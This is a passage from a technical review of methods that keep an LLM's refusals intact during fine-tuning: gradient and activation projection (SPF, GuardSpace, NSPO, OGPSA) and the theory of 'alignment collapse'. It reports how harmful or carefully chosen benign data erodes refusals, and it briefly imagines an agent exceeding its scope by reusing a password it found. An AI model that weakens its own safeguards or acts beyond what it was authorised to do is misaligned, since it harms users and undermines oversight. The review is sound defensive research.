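| 10%, after a change of coordinates | 14.7% |

For the last row, they rotated the input coordinates of each weight matrix to align with the strongest input directions on safety examples. They then froze the 10% of the new coordinates to which the safety loss was most sensitive. This protected refusals better than freezing half of the original weights. As in the two-weight example, a behaviour can look spread out in one set of coordinates and concentrated in another.

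The advantage was smaller in the chat version of the model. Freezing in the original coordinates cut average attack success from 20.8 to 9.2 per cent, and adding the rotation lowered it to 6.9 per cent. The rotated version also scored 1.4 points lower on the new task, so part of its extra safety may have come from learning less.

Freezing 1 per cent of the rotated coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10 per cent, but 1 per cent of a square matrix of width 4,096 is about 168,000 weight dimensions. SPF's ten output directions remove 40,960 dimensions from the same matrix. So the evidence from weights supports protecting a small share of the dimensions, which in a matrix of this size still means tens of thousands of dimensions or more.

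Freezing that 1 per cent was enough for the model to refuse every plain harmful request in the test. The model still answered 17 per cent of requests that used persuasion, and freezing 20 per cent lowered that figure only to 14 per cent. Tests with plain requests can therefore make refusal look easier to protect than it is.

### Refusal is only one kind of safe behaviour

All of these counts are for refusing harmful requests, but developers also want models to behave safely in other ways. A model should be honest about what it knows and what it has done, and when it acts as an agent, it should do only what its user has authorised. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in one program should not use a password it finds to change a different program.

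Refusal is probably the easiest of these behaviours to protect with a few directions, because the model makes roughly a yes-or-no decision and can express it in a standard phrase. Honest answers have no standard wording, and their honesty depends on the facts of each question. Staying within scope depends on permissions that vary by task, and the model may have to check them many times during a long task.

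Some evidence suggests that refusal and truthfulness are partly separate in the activations. Wollschläger and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, removing the refusal direction found by the older method lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction optimised to limit side effects lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, removing the optimised directions lowered the score about 40 per cent less on average, but none left it unchanged. The test does not show how many directions truthfulness depends on.

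We can't answer that question from SafeAnchor's combined safety score either. Pan and colleagues expect the number of directions to rise when safety training covers more varied behaviour than refusals.

In the Llama model, ten directions hold 85 per cent of the gradient energy for refusals, but reaching the same share for maths takes 1,000. If honest answers are as varied as maths solutions, their gradients may be similarly spread out. By this rough estimate, protecting 85 per cent of the energy for honesty would use about a quarter of the dimensions in a layer of width 4,096, before the developer had protected any of the model's skills.

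## Do safe behaviour and general capability use the same directions?

Even if refusals use only ten directions in a layer of width 4,096, protecting those ten can restrict later training if other abilities need them. Suppose one input direction is strong whenever a request involves a toxic substance. The model uses it both to refuse a request for poison and to answer a pharmacist who asks about safe doses. If a developer protects that direction, medical training can no longer change how the layer responds to it. Training can still change how the layer responds to the 4,086 directions outside the protected set, but those may not carry the information that the medical task needs.

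If safe behaviour and general capability use the same directions, they are entangled, an extreme case of the overlap that slows learning under strict projection. The published evidence looks contradictory. Researchers concluded from one set of experiments that safety and general learning share their directions so thoroughly that projection cannot separate them, but papers on several projection methods report protecting one from the other with almost no trade-off.

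### Looking for safety in the alignment update

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety directions in the alignment update, the change that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that refuses harmful requests. They studied five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Because alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, they made a narrower safety update too, by fine-tuning base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled for harm.

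The main experiments work as follows:

1. For each weight matrix, order the directions of the alignment or safety update by singular value decomposition, and take the strongest k.
2. Fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a maths mixture with 20 per cent harmful data.
3. Split the finished fine-tuning update into the part inside the k directions and the part outside them.
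4. Add only one of the two parts to the aligned model, and test the result. Parallel projection keeps the inside part, and orthogonal projection keeps the outside part.
5. Repeat with k directions picked at random from the same alignment update, and with k directions from a random matrix.

The number k ranged from 1 to 99 per cent of the available directions. Accuracy on GSM8K measured maths ability. A second language model scored answers to harmful requests for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

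The share of an update's energy inside the k directions rose linearly with k and was about the same for strong and random directions. A quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy, whether the model had trained on maths or on harmful answers. Measured by energy, new training overlaps with the alignment update no more than a random vector would, which is a result the free-room argument depends on.

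The effect on behaviour varied more. The table shows the share of the full change in score that remained when the model kept only a quarter of the directions. These shares are calculated from the averages.

| Model | Maths gain, strongest quarter | Maths gain, random quarter | Rise in harm, strongest quarter | Rise in harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
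| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In most cases, the strongest directions affected both maths and harm more than random directions with the same energy did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are sensitive to learning of any kind and do not encode safety. If so, the energy of a collision is a poor guide to the damage it does, because a small overlap can fall on the directions with the largest effects.

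Their claim that the strongest directions amplify both kinds of learning equally fits the table less well. Averaged over the five models, the strongest quarter kept 29 per cent of the maths gain and 37 per cent of the rise in harm, while a random quarter kept 20 and 13 per cent. This suggests that the strongest directions may amplify harm somewhat more than maths, but the evidence is weak because they rounded accuracy to whole percentage points and the 7B Qwen model gained only seven points in total. The difference also largely disappears for the mixed dataset, which resembles the case of a developer with contaminated training data. There, the strongest quarter kept about 27 per cent of the maths gain and 20 per cent of the rise in harm, compared with 19 and 12 per cent for a random quarter.

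The sizes of all these effects may be unreliable. When the 7B Qwen model kept 99 per cent of the directions, it retained less than half of its maths gain, even though the update lost only about 1 per cent of its energy. The same happened with random directions, so something else in the procedure, perhaps rounding, must weaken the projected updates. Comparisons between strong and random directions should still hold, because both went through the same procedure.

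### Removing the directions, and comparing them

For a protected subspace, the more relevant test is orthogonal projection, which removes chosen directions from an update. Ponkshe and colleagues applied it to the updates from the mixed dataset to try to remove the harmful part and keep the maths. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy both fell. Removing the strongest alignment directions was worse than removing random ones, because maths accuracy fell faster while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. This result comes from their graphs. The accompanying tables are labelled as parallel projection, and their scores rise with k, so they appear to show the results of keeping the directions rather than removing them.

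To test whether safety occupies some other subspace that the alignment update does not reveal, they compared the alignment, harmful and maths updates with each other, using the same kind of overlap score that SPF uses for refusal gradients. Alignment training creates safe behaviour and harmful training damages it, so if both act on a distinct safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. All three pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the alignment and harmful updates did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. In the aligned models they highlight, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.

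This could be partly because the maths and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same optimiser settings, whereas the alignment update came from the model developer's own training. That doesn't explain the results for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, in which the maths update overlapped most with the safety update. But their safety tuning was weak, lowering the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the developer's chat version. The safety update's strongest directions may therefore contain little of what makes the chat model refuse.

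They found a similar pattern in the activations. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text, and compared the subspaces that the activations spanned. The subspaces for the two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths subspace.

A refusal direction can still exist when the spans overlap. Suppose harmful requests have activations of +1 along some direction and harmless requests have activations of −1. Both sets span the same line, so their overlap is 1, but the sign separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable, low-dimensional subspace encodes safety alone and that a developer can edit it without affecting learned skills.

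Their conclusion held when they projected one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model, and when they repeated the weight experiments on a Llama model that had learned safety from pairs of better and worse answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 61 to 62 per cent in the 1.5B Qwen model and 64 to 65 per cent in the 3B model, whatever they projected. The maths losses therefore came from discarding new learning, and the projections did not damage what the models already knew.

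### Training refusals while protecting capability

Two methods protect general capability during safety training, which is the reverse of the usual setup. If safe behaviour and general capability needed the same directions, these methods should either weaken the safety training or fail to preserve the capability.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use reinforcement learning for the safety training. For each request, the model writes several answers, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Their method, NSPO, adds a projection:

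1. Before training, run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the model, and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K.
2. Find the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, which are the input directions ordered by energy.
3. Protect every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.0005.
4. At each training step, project the safety gradient onto the remaining directions.

As in null-space editing, the threshold makes the protection approximate. Protecting so many inputs exactly could leave no free directions. Niu and colleagues report the threshold but not the number of directions it protects, so their results don't show that general capability needs few directions.

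They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B chat models on seven safety benchmarks and seven capability benchmarks. The table shows a selection of the results, in per cent. The first two columns measure harmful answers, so lower is better.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama, after NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 93.2 |
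| Qwen, before | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| Qwen, after NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

The largest capability loss in either model was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The projection seems to have limited the loss. Without it, the same reinforcement learning made the models safe but significantly reduced their general capability. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, protected capability but removed much of the safety gain.

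*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects far fewer directions. Its method, OGPSA, computes one gradient on a dataset of helpful answers and another on a dataset about truthfulness, each from about 200 examples. It removes the safety gradient's components along these two directions, which it recomputes every few steps. At any moment, the protected subspace has two dimensions out of more than seven billion.

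Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B chat models were trained on 10,000 safety examples, first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer safer answers to less safe ones. The first two columns measure safety, and higher is better in every column.

| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama, ordinary | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
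| Llama, OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen, before | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen, OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

In Qwen, the projection restored almost all of the lost instruction following (IFEval) and most of the lost accuracy on short factual questions (SimpleQA), with little change in safety, but MMLU fell further than under ordinary training. The trade-off was worse in Llama, which lost about a third of the improvement on WildChat and still ended almost ten points below its starting IFEval score.

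These results are also evidence that safe behaviour and general capability are entangled. Removing two random directions from the safety gradient would take away about one part in four billion of its squared length, too little for a benchmark to detect. Removing these two raised Qwen's IFEval score by twelve points, so ordinary safety training must have been pushing the weights along them much harder than chance predicts. Even so, Qwen could learn most of the same safe behaviour without them.

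### Training a new task while protecting refusals

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, a method for keeping a model's refusals intact while it learns something else. The method has two parts, both based on the inputs each layer receives when the model processes harmful prompts.

The first part of GuardSpace chooses where a LoRA adapter starts. For each weight matrix W, it computes the covariance C = XXᵀ of the layer's inputs X on harmful prompts and finds the singular directions of WC. The strong directions contribute most to the layer's response to harmful prompts. GuardSpace freezes these and starts the adapter from the 128 weakest. The second part restricts the adapter throughout training. Instead of adding BA to the weight matrix, as ordinary LoRA does, GuardSpace adds BAP, where P projects an input onto the null space of C.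 The adapter therefore cannot change the layer's response to the stored harmful inputs.

They fine-tuned three chat models on sets of 1,000 examples, of which 10 per cent were harmful. For school maths (GSM8K), the table gives the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that were harmful and the percentage of maths answers that were correct. It includes two earlier defences that derive their directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base. Safe LoRA projects the adapter onto those directions after training, while AsFT penalises movement away from the alignment direction during training.

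| Method | Llama 2 7B, harmful | Llama 2 7B, maths | Qwen 2 7B, harmful | Qwen 2 7B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 49.0 |
| Plain LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 66.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 50.4 |
| AsFT | 14.4 | 26.0 | 7.2 | 63.4 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 | 3.2 | 65.4 |

The projector provides nearly all of the protection. Removing it from the Llama model while keeping the special starting point raised the share of harmful answers from 3.6 to 52 per cent, but raised maths accuracy only from 28.0 to 28.6 per cent. The projection therefore reduced the maths gain by about 4 per cent. In the third model, Gemma 2 9B, GuardSpace kept harmful answers to 2.8 per cent, but this result is little help in measuring how much protection limits learning. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's maths accuracy from 77.2 to about 70 per cent with or without GuardSpace,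 so there was no gain for protection to reduce.

GuardSpace may protect many directions despite its small effect on learning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't state the number, but their test of how many harmful prompts the projector needs gives some idea. With 120 prompts, 24.8 per cent of the model's answers were still harmful, and with more than 220 the figure fell to between 4 and 6 per cent. If each prompt has 15 tokens, 120 prompts span at most 1,800 input directions and 220 span at most 3,300. The real numbers may be much lower, because prompts share words and grammar. Still, effective protection may have taken up a large part of a 4,096-wide layer while leaving enough room to learn from 1,000 examples.

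### The same mixture, opposite results

The results conflict most sharply for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, trained on data that is 20 per cent harmful and otherwise maths. Ponkshe and colleagues found that projection lowered harm and maths accuracy together. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that GuardSpace cut harmful answers from 60.0 to 2.4 per cent, while maths accuracy went from 24.6 to 24.4 per cent. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights on a much larger dataset, but three other differences between the experiments probably matter more.

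Methods differ in how they choose which directions to protect. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions of an alignment update by size, but the largest changes need not be the ones that produce refusals. Suppose alignment moved a matrix by ten units along a direction that makes the model follow the chat format, and by one unit along a perpendicular direction that makes it refuse. The format direction has a hundred times the energy, which is the square of the size, so a method that protects the strongest direction protects the format and leaves refusal unprotected. GuardSpace avoids this by running harmful prompts through the model and protecting the directions the model uses to process them.

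The methods also act on different sides of the weight matrix. In the formulas of Ponkshe and colleagues, the projection multiplies the update from the left, which removes output directions. For an update Δ and an input x, the layer's response changes by PΔx, so the same output directions are removed whether x comes from a maths problem or a request for malware. GuardSpace puts the projector on the right. The response then changes by ΔPx, which is zero for stored harmful inputs but can be large for a maths problem. An input projection can therefore restrict changes for one kind of request more than for another, as long as their inputs differ. Output projections can still be useful, since SPF uses them and lost only about 2 per cent of a maths gain even though the safety and task gradients were negatively correlated. But SPF recomputes its directions from a refusal at each step instead of taking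 them from a finished update.

The last difference is timing, and a model with two weights, x and y, shows why it matters. Suppose both weights start at zero, a new task has the loss ½(x + y − 1)², and refusals depend only on x.

- Ordinary training moves both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), which solves the task but changes x.
- Removing the x part afterwards gives (0, 0.5). Refusals are intact, but the weights now sum to only half of what the task needs.
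- Projecting at every step lets only y move. Training ends at (0, 1), which solves the task and leaves refusals intact.

Projection after training measures how much of a finished update lies along the protected directions, but not whether training would have found another solution without them. If the task's loss were ½(x − 1)², where x is the protected coordinate, there would be no other solution, and projecting at every step would also fail. That would be entanglement in the strong sense. The experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues do not distinguish it from the milder case, in which the model happened to use the shared directions but did not need them.

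The results for Qwen 2 fit this explanation. Safe LoRA and AsFT both use the difference between aligned and base weights, but Safe LoRA kept 8 per cent of plain LoRA's maths gain, while AsFT kept 83 per cent and also produced fewer harmful answers. In Llama, Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the maths gain and most of the harm. So Safe LoRA, which projects after training, tended to keep or lose the maths gain and the harm together, as Ponkshe and colleagues would predict. The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because AsFT applies a penalty instead of a projection.

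Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not discuss the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, so this reconciliation is an inference from separate experiments. A researcher could test it directly with two more runs. The first would project the alignment directions out at every training step. If this preserved the model's maths ability and its refusals, timing would explain most of the disagreement. The second would apply GuardSpace's projector only after training had finished, and if that preserved both, the choice of directions would explain most of the disagreement.

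### How far the low cost extends

Defenders of projection can reply to Ponkshe and colleagues that protected directions need not be specific to safety. GuardSpace preserves the model's response to everything in harmful prompts, including ordinary grammar and chat formatting, and this does no harm if the model can learn the new task using other directions. Ponkshe and colleagues could answer that such tasks are the easy ones. A developer who needs to change how the model handles grammar or formatting, for instance to teach it a new language, would need to change the directions that GuardSpace protects.

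The GuardSpace experiments used narrow tasks, namely school maths, judging whether a film review is positive, and sorting news stories by topic. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored 28.9 per cent on the film reviews, well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. It was probably failing to answer in the required form, in which case much of the later rise to 95.6 per cent came from learning the form. Maths is a better test, but a gain of 14 points from 1,000 examples is a small amount of learning compared with a full round of training on medicine or law. SafeAnchor's results on those domains were less encouraging, since strict projection of about eight directions per layer lost 18 per cent of the gain.

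NSPO and OGPSA are tested on a wider range of abilities, but they most reliably protect the abilities their reference data cover. NSPO takes some of its protected examples from GSM8K, which is also one of its benchmarks. Sun and colleagues show this dependence directly by protecting one direction at a time in Qwen during preference training. Without protection, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.3 to 1.6 per cent. It fell only to 3.2 when they protected the truthfulness direction, but to 1.9 when they protected the helpfulness direction. Protecting the truthfulness direction left instruction following slightly worse than no protection did. They also tried projecting with the input-based method of Saha and colleagues when the model learned safety by imitating safe answers instead. The SimpleQA score was 1.1 per cent with that method, compared with 3.6 with OGPSA.

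A developer could protect more abilities by adding more reference data, but the experiments of Niu and colleagues suggest that this can weaken safety training. When they raised the number of general examples used for the projection from 500 to 2,000, general capability improved and safety got worse. They attribute this to the smaller null space that more examples leave. Changing the eigenvalue threshold produced the same trade-off, because stricter protection left the model less room to learn refusals. So even within a single round of training, and with models of seven and eight billion weights, free directions were scarce enough for broader protection to interfere with new learning.

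None of these experiments measures how much is lost by protecting refusals and general skills at once. NSPO trains refusals in directions that general tasks barely use, and GuardSpace trains new skills in directions that harmful prompts barely use. A company that wants to add legal knowledge while preserving both refusals and existing skills has to find directions that harmful prompts and general tasks barely use but that are still useful for law. The dilemma of disjoint and overlapping tasks applies here too. If the two protected subspaces are disjoint, their dimensions add up, and each subspace may already be large. If they overlap, a legal task that shares the same inputs has little room to learn.

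## Do protected directions stay protected as training continues?

Several methods, including GuardSpace from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, choose their protected directions before fine-tuning starts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which label requests as harmful or harmless. It computes a safety subspace once, from the original model's activations, and keeps it fixed throughout fine-tuning.

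A subspace measured in this way describes the model at one set of weights, and training changes those weights. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that this makes such defences fail, because ordinary training turns towards the sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them.

### How training bends towards a sensitive direction

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero, and refusals depend only on x. The new task has the loss

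½(y − 1)² + ½(x + y)²,

which is lowest at x = −1 and y = 1. Its gradient is (x + y, x + 2y − 1), or (0, −1) at the start. The gradient has no x component, so the task seems to leave refusals alone.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0, 0.1). This change in y creates a slope along x, so the gradient there is (0.1, −0.8). The second step moves the weights to (−0.01, 0.18), and the third moves them to (−0.027, 0.245).

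The Hessian of the new task's loss, H, describes how the slope changes. Let g be the starting gradient and t the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. After a short time, the weights have moved by about

−t g + ½t² H g.

In the example, Hg is (−1, −2), so x is about −½t². If the refusal loss has curvature λ along x, the harm is ½λx², or λt⁴/8. Doubling the training time quadruples the movement along x and multiplies the harm by 16.

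Springer and colleagues generalise this with three requirements, which they call the alignment instability condition:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the Fisher matrix F of the protected behaviour has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε. The eigenvectors of the d large eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.
- Initial orthogonality: the part of g inside the sensitive subspace has a length of at most ε.
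- Curvature coupling: Hg has a part inside the sensitive subspace. In symbols, ‖F^½ P Hg‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto that subspace and F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its curvature.

They prove that the weighted movement inside the sensitive subspace is then at least ½γt², minus a term proportional to εt and an error of order t³. Squaring and halving the main term gives harm of γ²t⁴/8. They suggest that safety can seem to fail suddenly because t⁴ stays tiny at first and then rises fast. If g overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, the movement grows in proportion to t and the harm grows in proportion to t².

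### Limits of the fourth-power law

The theorem describes training without projection. If a developer removes the x component from every step in the example, x stays at zero however long training lasts. Training ends at (0, ½), and the task loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25 instead of to zero. Curvature coupling then limits learning of the new task but leaves refusals intact. So the theorem doesn't support the claim by Springer and colleagues that null-space projection gives only temporary protection. That claim depends on the sensitive subspace moving during training, and they acknowledge that their argument wouldn't apply to a projection that tracked the subspace as it moved.

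They also assume that the starting model is optimal for the protected behaviour. An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition, that the harm near the starting point is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus an error proportional to the cube of the step's length. But this condition still fails if a step can improve the behaviour in proportion to its length, because for small steps that improvement is larger than the error allows. Real chat models probably don't meet the condition. Mistral, for example, refused far more harmful requests after maths training with SPF than before it, so its refusals had plenty of room to improve.

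It is reasonable to assume that the curvature coupling is non-zero, because an exact zero would be a coincidence, but its size also matters. If Hg pointed in a random direction, only about d/n of its squared length would lie in the sensitive subspace, and the drift would be negligible. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ because they consider the second derivatives too computationally demanding. The full Hessian is too large to compute, but γ depends only on the product Hg, which a developer can estimate from two extra gradients. Researchers already compute such products when they estimate Hessian spectra.

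The law also covers only early training, and the proof does not establish how long that phase lasts. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B during ordinary fine-tuning on code. The rate was 1.5 per cent at the start, 28.5 after five passes through the data, 36.4 after ten and 45.0 after twenty. Each doubling of the training time multiplied the total rise by about 1.3, whereas fourth-power growth would have multiplied it by 16. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns log-probabilities, not attack success, but any fourth-power phase had probably ended before the fifth pass.

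Another gap in the proof is that its lower bound on the harm is a t⁴ term minus an error of order t³, and for small t the error can be the larger of the two. For example, suppose refusals depend on x + ½y² instead of x alone, with harm of 50(x + ½y²)². At the starting point only x is sensitive, and all three requirements hold as before. Early training takes x to about −½t² and y to about t. This path curves along with the set of safe weights, so the two terms nearly cancel and the harm grows only as t⁶.

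Springer and colleagues consider a similar case in another appendix, where they let the sensitive subspace rotate. Their result there requires γ to exceed a constant ρ, which is larger when the subspace rotates faster. The modified example doesn't meet that requirement. The three original requirements alone therefore don't make harm inevitable, contrary to the paper's main claim.

### What their experiments measured

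Springer and colleagues first tested whether sensitivity is low-rank. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, compressed each matrix's gradient to 4,096 random coordinates, and found that the eigenvalues of F fell steeply. Part of this drop was guaranteed, because F was built from 100 gradients and so has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 100 safety examples with 100 science questions in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The largest eigenvalue made up 49 per cent of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27 per cent for science. Safety was more concentrated, although the similar wording of refusals may account for some of the difference.

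Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets. Another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
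| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Earlier researchers had used gradient matching to pick the selected instructions, which are harmless examples that damage safety when used in fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness did not change when it was trained with LoRA on summaries or maths.

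For each finished update, they computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, in the compressed coordinates. The score is twice the harm that the Fisher formula predicts. With full fine-tuning, it separated the bad advice and harmful answers from the benign datasets, but did not clearly distinguish the selected instructions. With LoRA, it had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

A score for a finished update can't show whether training moved into the sensitive subspace from the first step or curved towards it later. The paper's experiments don't track drift over time or apply a projection, so the t⁴ law remains untested.

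Other evidence is mixed on whether gradients start out orthogonal. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* finds that maths and code gradients mostly oppose the safety gradient, which suggests direct overlap. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that benign examples with little gradient conflict damaged safety about as much as random examples or those with the most conflict, so curvature may account for more of the damage. But in the table, the selected instructions damaged the fully fine-tuned Llama far more than random ones did, so the choice of examples matters at least sometimes.

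### When the sensitive direction turns

In the modified example, refusals depend on x + ½y², so the sensitive direction changes with y. It starts along x, and by the time y reaches ½ it has turned 27 degrees, to (1, ½). A fixed projector that blocks only x allows movement in y, and so allows some harm. The table compares it with a projector recomputed after every very small step.

| Projection | Final weights (x, y) | Remaining task loss | Harm to refusals |
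|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1) | 0 | 12.5 |
| Fixed at the start | (0, ½) | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Recomputed each step | (−½, 1) | 0.125 | About 0 |

The fixed projector prevents most of the harm, but recomputing the projector gives better refusals and task performance. Recomputing lets x change together with y, a safe combined movement that the fixed projector blocks.

GuardSpace has a different weakness, which involves harmful prompts that were not stored. An exact null-space constraint on every trained layer's inputs would preserve the model's responses to the stored prompts however far training went, although Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as a snapshot defence. But a new harmful prompt's inputs may fall partly outside the stored span. Training can change how early layers respond to that part, and later layers then receive inputs that the projector does not cover.

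### Recomputing the directions at every step

SPF, the method from *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, computes a new safety gradient at each step, so it doesn't depend on a snapshot. The paper also bounds how far the safety loss can drift. Suppose the safety loss has curvature of at most K in any direction. A step Δ then raises it by at most

(safety gradient) · Δ + ½K‖Δ‖².

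If projection makes the step orthogonal to the safety gradient, the slope term vanishes. Only the curvature term remains, and it is proportional to the square of the learning rate η. Halving η cuts the bound for each step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps needed, so the bound for the whole run halves. Adding up the steps gives

rise in safety loss ≤ Kη × (fall in task loss) + a term for random batches.

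For a fixed total training time, the last term shrinks as η².

Whether this is reassuring depends on K, which the paper does not measure. SPF's experiments used a learning rate of 0.00002. At that rate, if the task loss falls by 1, the main term is 0.02 when K is 1,000 and about 1.6 when K is 82,000, the size of the largest eigenvalue Granziol estimated for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on Wikipedia text.

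The bound also leaves out errors in the projection. SPF removes only the roughly ten strongest directions of the safety gradient, so part of the slope term can remain. Lowering the learning rate η shrinks that part proportionally at each step, but training then needs proportionally more steps, so the total does not fall. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient and can reintroduce movement that the projection removed.

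SPF's results over longer training are more encouraging than the theorem alone. When Llama was trained on harmful answers under DeepAlign, a defence that limits changes to the first few tokens of an answer, attack success rose from 4.6 per cent after five passes to 26.4 per cent after twenty. Under SPF, it moved towards zero as training continued, whether the training data was harmful answers, maths or code. Maths accuracy stayed above 84 per cent. Some of this success comes from SPF's tendency to strengthen refusals during training, so the results support recomputing the directions but do not show that the original ones stayed the same.

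### How fast the directions turn

SafeAnchor provides the closest measurement for safe behaviour. Guo and colleagues report average cosines of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 between successive sets of protected directions, which correspond to turns of about 24, 27 and 30 degrees. Between the first set and the last, the cosine was 0.82, or about 35 degrees. At that angle, about a third of the squared length of the final directions lies outside the original subspace, so a projector fixed at the start would not protect that part. These turns happened while SafeAnchor was protecting the model, so ordinary training might produce larger ones.

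Some of the measured rotation may be estimation error. If the three turns had been in unrelated directions, the overall cosine would have been about 0.70. The measured figure is higher, so either later turns partly reversed earlier ones or noise lowered every comparison by a similar amount. SPF's data give only a rough guide to the size of this noise, because SPF and SafeAnchor estimate directions differently. In SPF, the directions estimated from one refusal and from a batch at the same weights had an overlap score above 0.8. A score of exactly 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, similar to one of SafeAnchor's turns.

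*No Subspace to Track* (2026) finds an extreme version of the problem in general training gradients. Some training methods save memory by keeping only a gradient's strongest directions and refreshing them periodically. In Pythia-1B, each refresh replaced the old directions with nearly perpendicular ones, at average angles of 86 to 90 degrees. For a pre-trained model with 160 million weights, the angle was about 63 degrees, because roughly 39 directions recurred from one estimate to the next. When many directions are almost equally strong, a little noise can change which ones rank highest. A developer could measure this noise by estimating the safety directions twice at the same weights, from different examples, and then count only rotation that exceeds the difference between the two estimates.

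Developers can also limit how far directions turn during training by penalising rotation. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) measures how far a safety adapter's output directions turn during the adapter's own training. In two Gemma models and a Llama model, they turned by 41 to 54 degrees. Adding a preservation loss cut this to between 10 and 13 degrees but somewhat reduced performance. These measurements cover only the directions the adapter writes to, and refusals may depend on others too.

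In *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) argue that rotation need not increase the number of important directions. They trained an image network on ten groups of photographs, one after another, with no protection. The subspace of its final representations rotated by 65 degrees, and accuracy on the first group fell from 77 to 9 per cent. Retraining only the final classifier brought accuracy back to about 70 per cent on average, and this needed only seven to nine of the 512 dimensions at every stage.

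They conclude that preserving eight directions would be enough throughout, but they did not test this. Each group had ten classes, so the classifier's weight matrix could never use more than ten directions. The directions themselves may also change even if their number stays stable.

### When the curvature changes too

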